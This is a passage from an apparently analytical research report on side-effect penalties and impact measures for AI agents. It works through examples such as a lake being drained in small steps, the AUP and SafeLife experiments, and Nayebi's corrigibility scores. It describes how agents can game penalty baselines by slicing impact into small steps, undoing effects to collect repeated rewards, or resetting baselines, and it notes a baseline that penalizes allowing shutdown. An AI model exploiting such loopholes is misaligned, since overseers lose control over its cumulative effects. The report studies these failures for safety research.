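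In the lake example, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.5 per missing unit per step. An agent that can't return water therefore takes a unit only on the last step of each block, just as it waited for the last step of the episode under the starting-state baseline. The table shows how long the lake lasts and how much an agent that could return water would save by undoing a delivery from the first step of a block (own arithmetic).

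| Steps per block | Steps until the lake is empty | Penalties saved by undoing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 49.5 |

Longer blocks slow the drift but give the agent a stronger incentive to undo its effects. No block length limits the total drift unless the episode ends first. The slowdown also depends on the pump being slow, because an agent that can pump any amount at once empties the lake on the last step of the first block.

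The timing of the resets could instead depend on the task. For tasks with infrequent rewards, Flo describes resetting the baseline to the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. Krakovna specified that later states should then be compared with how the world would have developed from that point without the agent, since the rewarded state would soon be out of date.

This handles two of the hardest earlier examples correctly. The agent that saves a vase from the conveyor belt gets its reward at that moment, so the new baseline has the vase off the belt, and putting it back would count as a change. The agent that leaves the door open on its way to the shop gets no reward until it arrives. The open door counts against it until then, so it closes the door (own inference).

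This baseline fails in the lake example, where the agent earns a reward for every unit. Each reward restarts the baseline, so it restarts on every step and the agent empties the lake, as it does under the stepwise baseline. An agent that has already caused a large side effect would also have a reason to seek a trivial reward, because after the restart that side effect would no longer count toward the penalty (own inference).

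### Penalizing only a new maximum

The next rule is an invented illustration. The designers record the largest deviation from the starting state so far, $M_t$, and penalize the agent only when it sets a new record:

$$\beta\,(M_t - M_{t-1})$$

If the agent drains the lake to 80 units, it is penalized only once for the 20 units it removed, however many steps it takes. Refilling the lake neither adds to the penalty nor reduces it. The designers can also square the record before taking the difference, as with the squared total earlier, so that the agent stops partway.

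Under this rule the agent can still gain by undoing its deliveries, because it is penalized only when the deviation sets a new record. An agent that delivers a unit, pumps it back from the customer and delivers it again is penalized only for the first delivery. Over 100 steps it can make 50 deliveries and be penalized once. At a weight of 0.8 this earns 49.2, while draining the lake would earn 20, so the agent prefers to keep taking the customers' water back (own arithmetic, assuming that pumping itself doesn't reduce the reward). A reward for water that customers still hold would stop this. But if the deviation combines several kinds of harm, the agent could also repair one kind and then cause another without setting a new record.

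### Comparing with safe or expected behaviour

In the winding road example, the problem comes from treating inaction as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road. Measured against that default, ordinary steering would have almost no impact, while spilling coffee would count as an impact. They warn that such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task.

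One proposal in the discussion under Flo's summary is to train a less capable policy and compare the agent with it at each step. In another online exchange, a participant suggested comparing an agent with what people expected it to do. If every driver fell unconscious, there would be crashes everywhere, so each person who drives normally has an enormous effect on everyone else compared with inaction, but almost none compared with what people expect. The participant meant this as an account of what people call impact and took no position on whether it would prevent catastrophes. Someone pointed out in reply that this baseline needs a lot of information from people, whose expectations may be vague or contradictory.

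Expectations can also drift. If people come to expect the agent to repeat its last step, the lake agent incurs a penalty of 0.5 for the first unit it draws and none for the other 99, because a unit per step is now normal. Its total penalty for draining the lake is 0.5, compared with 50 under the ordinary stepwise baseline (own arithmetic). Designers can avoid this drift by fixing a safe policy in advance to compare against. But if each comparison starts from the current state, it still leaves out every earlier draw, and the agent can slice as before.

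Participants in the same discussion also considered using the state of the world just before the action as the baseline. A car still on the road is then close to the baseline, and a crash is far from it. But an agent that is running and could avoid shutdown would incur a large penalty for letting people switch it off.

### A guarantee for many rounds

A recent design uses that last baseline but gives obedience more weight than impact. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, sets out to build an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. It adds up five scores with decreasing weights: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are meant to stop the task reward from outweighing the others. The impact score is

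$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\big|$$

where $b$ is what the agent believes about the world before its action, $b'$ is what it believes afterwards, and the $u_i$ are $k$ auxiliary goals. Each round starts from the latest belief, which already includes all earlier drift.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round, in which the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. The best policy is to wait, tell the truth and leave the auxiliary goals unaffected. A later theorem covers $T$ rounds and bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or incurs an impact penalty.

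When the agent's learned scores and its planning are both exact, that probability is zero. Small steps then can't add up to a change in the auxiliary goals, because each step changes them by zero. But the same condition also prevents useful work. For example, if the water level is one of the auxiliary goals, the agent can't take even the first unit. The proof assumes that an option with no impact is always available (own inference).

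The result also depends on the smallest penalty that can occur, $|c_{\min}|$. The weight on impact has to exceed $2B/|c_{\min}|$ times the weight on the task, where $B$ is the largest possible task utility. If taking one unit from a lake of 100 changes the score by 0.01, the ratio has to exceed $200B$, or $20{,}000B$ if the agent can take a hundredth of a unit (own arithmetic). The designers therefore need to know in advance the smallest amount the agent can take.

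With imperfect learning or planning, the bound on the probability of failure is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$$

which grows with every round. The proof also requires that the benefit of behaving well now exceed anything that might happen later. Nayebi concludes that suitable weights can achieve this for discount factors below 1/3 at best, and relies on limiting the size of rewards above that. The stated order of the weights seems to require a discount factor below 1/9, because the weight on impact has to be smaller than each of the three weights above it (own derivation). Even at 0.1, the sum is 111 after three rounds and more than a billion after ten, so the bound says something only if the errors are minuscule. Limiting the size of rewards doesn't obviously help, since it shrinks the present benefit along with the later ones.

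Nayebi also models the gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Every action raises the meter by an amount that reflects its risk, plus some noise. If the agent avoids all the failures above, the probability that the meter ever passes a level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds, this gives 0.996, barely below the trivial bound of 1 (own arithmetic). The proof also assumes that no action raises the expected loss of control above what doing nothing would bring. This excludes an agent whose actions each raise the meter by 0.001, even though such an agent could reach 1 after 1,000 actions.

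Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but an agent that passes a check of 1,000 steps may still misbehave on the next one. Nayebi considers the impact signal workable for chats of about 4,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) and lists extending it to agents that use tools for hours as future work.

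## What the experiments have tested

An experiment can reveal salami-slicing only if the agent has time to make many small changes and the researchers compare the final state with what it would have been without the agent. They need this comparison because penalties under a stepwise baseline can stay small while the total impact grows. The early experiments don't allow many small changes. A later one comes close to meeting both conditions, though its aim was to study side effects in general.

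### One side effect per level

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, tested AUP in five small grid worlds with a limit of 20 steps per episode. Each level contains one side effect that the agent should avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- Correction: disabling the off switch.
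- Offset: putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The main agent planned nine steps ahead with a simulator and compared inaction rollouts of the same length. The researchers then varied the design to see which levels each version failed.

| Version | Levels failed | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | 0 of 5 | – |
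| Stepwise baseline, one-step comparison | 1 | Correction |
| Stepwise baseline, only losses penalized | 1 | Correction |
| Initial-inaction baseline | 1 | Offset |
| Starting-state baseline | 2 | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability (initial inaction, only losses) | 2 | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | 3 | Options, Damage, Correction |

These counts favour the stepwise baseline, but the levels mostly test for faults in the other baselines. Interference reveals a fault in the starting-state baseline, and Offset reveals one in the initial-inaction baseline. No level has a door that the agent should close behind it, or a stock that it can run down gradually.

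An environment with a single vase or crate can't show impact accumulating, because a vase is either whole or broken and the step that breaks it causes the entire deviation. The largest single-step penalty, the sum of penalties and the drift are therefore equal, and the agent can't split the impact into smaller steps. The same applies to Krakovna and colleagues' Vase, Sushi and Box environments.

Experiments that vary the impact budget have the same limitation. In the first version of their paper, from February 2019, Turner and colleagues trained a learning agent for 6,000 episodes at each setting and averaged the results over 50 trials. They scored it 1 for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect. Their budget $N$ corresponds to a penalty weight of $100/N$, so the default of 150 is a weight of about 0.67. As with the penalty weight, a budget that was too small (below 100) kept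 the agent from finishing the task, and one that was too large let it push the crate into the corner. But the level has only one possible side effect, so the budget determines only whether that effect happens, and the experiment can't show how many small effects an agent would fit into the same budget.

A worked example in the same version comes closer. A vacuum robot can suck up dirt, dump it and suck it up again, and its reward for the $k$th time is $0.5^k$. The only auxiliary goal is the robot's own reward, and the unit of impact is the effect of a short stall. Each suck then incurs the same penalty, $1/(N\gamma)$, so the robot continues only while

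$$k < \log_2(N\gamma)$$

At the default settings, this allows seven sucks, and doubling $N$ allows one more. Dumping the dirt adds another penalty, so the robot may stop slightly sooner.

The robot stops repeating the action here because its reward halves each time, although the penalty appears to stop it. Similarly, the lake agent stopped at 30 units because its customers needed no more water. If every suck earned 1, the robot would continue until the episode ended, incurring a penalty of about 0.013 per cycle (own derivation). Turner and colleagues acknowledged that, in general, they couldn't guarantee a limit on the total penalty because they didn't assume any limit on lifetime reward.

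### Many side effects in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test world. They thought impact measures such as AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, tested AUP in SafeLife.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread chaotically. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells and can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a cell next to it. No cell is born or dies on its own in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

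The task reward ignores green cells, which represent things people want the agent to leave alone. To score side effects, the researchers ran the starting world without the agent for as many steps as the episode lasted, then compared the resulting green cells with those in the actual final state. They measured the difference using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least amount of moving needed to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern typically adds about 4.

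This score measures cumulative drift from the initial-inaction baseline. In training, however, the agent received a version of AUP's stepwise penalty that averages the changes over the auxiliary goals. It has no divisor that grows with the agent's power, so it doesn't allow the easy thousandfold gains of the 2019 version. But it compares only one step of action with one step of inaction. The discount factor of 0.97 reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 5% of its value (own arithmetic), so damage that unfolds slowly may barely affect the penalty.

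Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal because, with billions of possible states, the agent could not have learned its attainable utilities for completely random goals. They trained a network on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress what the agent saw into one number, and treated that number as a reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain. It then trained on the penalized task for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

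The researchers compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and used standard learning algorithms, one PPO and the other DQN. Another had an AUP penalty whose auxiliary goal came from a random projection of the screen instead of a trained network. The last, called Naive, used a starting-state baseline and received a penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the episode. Agents earned reward for grey cells in marked areas in the three "append" tasks, and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. Only append-spawn had objects that created new cells at random. Each task used four sets of eight levels, with several random seeds per set, and the researchers tested the agents on their training levels. In the table, "no penalty" means the PPO agent.

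| Task | AUP side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP reward, relative to no penalty | Naive compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

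The stepwise penalty reduced the cumulative score on all four tasks, but only by about a quarter on prune-still-easy. If the unpenalized agent in append-still disturbed ten patterns, for a score of about 40, the AUP agent would disturb about six (own arithmetic). The random-projection agent didn't reduce side effects on prune-still-easy.

Naive did well on side effects in the still levels. The starting-state and initial-inaction baselines coincide there, so its training penalty was close to the score the researchers used. In append-spawn, where the baselines differ, it wandered erratically.

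SafeLife is the best evidence that a stepwise penalty can limit cumulative damage over a long episode. In append-still, episodes averaged about 780 steps with AUP and 472 without a penalty. But an agent gains from slicing when each small change brings more reward than penalty, as each unit of lake water does. An agent in SafeLife gets no reward for destroying a green cell and does so mainly when the cell is in its way. The final score also doesn't show whether the damage came from one disturbance that spread or from hundreds of small ones. To find out, the researchers would have to compare each step's penalty with the drift at that point (own inference).

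A proof in the same paper shows how small steps might add up. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way, then for any reward between 0 and 1 per step, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

Turner and colleagues use this to show that AUP penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly. At a discount factor of 0.97, a change that the agent can undo in one step shifts attainable utility by at most 1, where the maximum possible shift is 33. But undoing a hundred such changes in the same direction may take a hundred steps, which raises the limit to 31.7 (this report's calculation). A chain of easily reversible steps could therefore shift attainable utility almost as much as an irreversible action.

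In a separate series of runs on append-still-easy, the default agent obtained 98% of the unpenalized reward with just over half the side effects. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving entirely. Side effects tended to increase when the agent had to learn more levels. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in the small grid worlds.

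### Experiments since 2025

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a stepwise penalty in six grid worlds of 7 by 5 cells. In the simplest one, 99.5% of the vats survived with the penalty and 3.8% without it. In a harder level without a trapped person, the figures were 67% and 50%. The published route for that level avoids smashing any vats, so the averages suggest training didn't reliably produce this behaviour. The researchers counted the vats left at the end, which measures drift, but a level with few vats leaves little room for slicing. They also describe their environment as insufficiently complex.

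*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the structure of AUP but allows other scores in place of attainable utilities. Its method adjusts the penalty weight during operation, using statistical techniques that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee covers slicing only if the definition of an undesirable outcome includes gradual loss. If the definition includes only single draws above ten units, an agent that drains the lake one unit at a time has a failure rate of zero (own inference).

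Agents built on large language models now carry out long tasks, but a long task can involve few changes to the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the agent made only two changes outside itself, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A test of slicing would have to count such changes as well as steps. The paper also notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If each operation came with an allowance of unpenalized impact, the failures would quadruple the total allowance (own arithmetic).

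Research on these agents mostly tests whether they finish the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) surveys the gap between what a model can do in one step and what a system built on it can reliably complete over many steps, and lists accumulating error among the causes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) grades progress on 46 long computer tasks and finds that agents often fail because they can't sustain progress, check their work or finish within budget. Progress scores don't measure drift, since an agent can complete a task perfectly and still leave hundreds of small unwanted changes behind.

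A method from *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) could help measure those changes. It predicts an agent's performance on a long task from its performance on matched shorter ones, then measures how far the actual result differs from the prediction. If an agent completes each of ten stages 95% of the time, the simplest prediction is that it completes all ten about 60% of the time (this report's arithmetic). For side effects, researchers could add up the changes an agent makes in short tasks and compare the sum with the drift after one long task (this report's suggestion).

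The search for this report found no direct test of salami-slicing, either in agents with a stepwise penalty or in language-model agents on long tasks. But it consisted of only one query for each kind of agent on the preprint server arXiv, and the first query was limited to work from 2025 onwards. The search for tests on language-model agents did not cover forums, news or the wider web, or research on how documents and code deteriorate when people delegate long stretches of work to such agents.

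### What a penalty does to a trained agent

Turner later added a warning to his essays on AUP, saying he now considers it a misconception to think of a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He writes that in many cases reward acts more like a learning rate that sets how strongly each piece of data changes the network. On this view, training with a penalty makes some behaviours more likely but needn't produce an agent that tries to keep its penalty low.

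The lake calculations assume an agent that maximizes reward minus penalties. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* fit this assumption because they search for the plan with the highest score. A trained network may instead fail to slice even where slicing would raise its score, because it never tried a long series of small draws during training. Or it may drain a lake at a penalty weight where draining lowers its score, because it learned to pump in an environment where pumping raised its score (own inference).

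The SafeLife results fit the warning. In append-spawn, the AUP agent earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward, which would be impossible if the unpenalized agent had already maximized task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal behaviour but not necessarily of learned behaviour.

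The incentives still matter despite this warning. Krakovna and colleagues' agents in Vase were also trained, and under most measures with the initial-inaction baseline they learned to put the vase back on the belt. An agent can therefore learn to exploit the loophole in a small world that it explores thoroughly. Whether agents also learn to do so over hundreds of small steps has to be settled by experiment.

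### The lake as a grid world

The lake example would make a cheap test. Suppose the lake holds 100 units and an episode lasts 100 steps. On each step, the agent can pump up to ten whole units from the lake to the customers, pump up to ten back, or do nothing. It earns 1 for every unit it delivers, including units it has delivered before. Nothing is discounted, and the penalty weight is 0.6. (At 0.5, delivering a unit and pumping it back would break even under a proportional stepwise penalty, which would blur the result.)

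The experiment combines each of the three baselines with a proportional penalty, a squared penalty and one that ignores the first unit of deviation. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers record the units missing at the end, the sum of the penalties and the units the agent pumped back. As long as only the agent changes the lake, the starting-state and initial-inaction baselines should give the same results, which checks the code. The table shows what a perfect planner would do (own derivation).

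| Baseline | Penalty | Units missing at the end | Sum of penalties | Units pumped back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Proportional | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Stepwise | Squared | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Stepwise | First unit free | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Either fixed baseline | Proportional | At most 10 | 300 | About 500 |
| Either fixed baseline | Squared | At most 1 | 30 | About 50 |
| Either fixed baseline | First unit free | About 10 | About 270 | About 500 |

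The sum of penalties would be a poor guide to drift here. It is 300 where the lake stays nearly full, because the agent keeps delivering water and taking it back, and zero in one case where the lake ends up empty. Under the squared stepwise penalty, the planner takes exactly one unit per step, because a single draw of ten would earn 10 and incur a penalty of 60. Under the proportional penalty, it has no preference between large and small draws.

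A second set of runs would add a farmer who draws one unit of water every five steps, and would let the agent block the farmer's ditch. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent has a reason to block the ditch even if it has taken no water. Under the initial-inaction baseline, it gains from blocking the ditch only if doing so offsets its own withdrawals.

Researchers should run a trained agent alongside the planner in every condition. If the planner slices and the trained agent doesn't, the formula permits slicing but training hasn't produced it. They should also repeat the still-lake runs with 1,000 units and 1,000 steps. The planner's drift should then grow tenfold under the stepwise baseline, with no increase in the largest single-step penalty. It should stay at about ten units or fewer under the fixed baselines.
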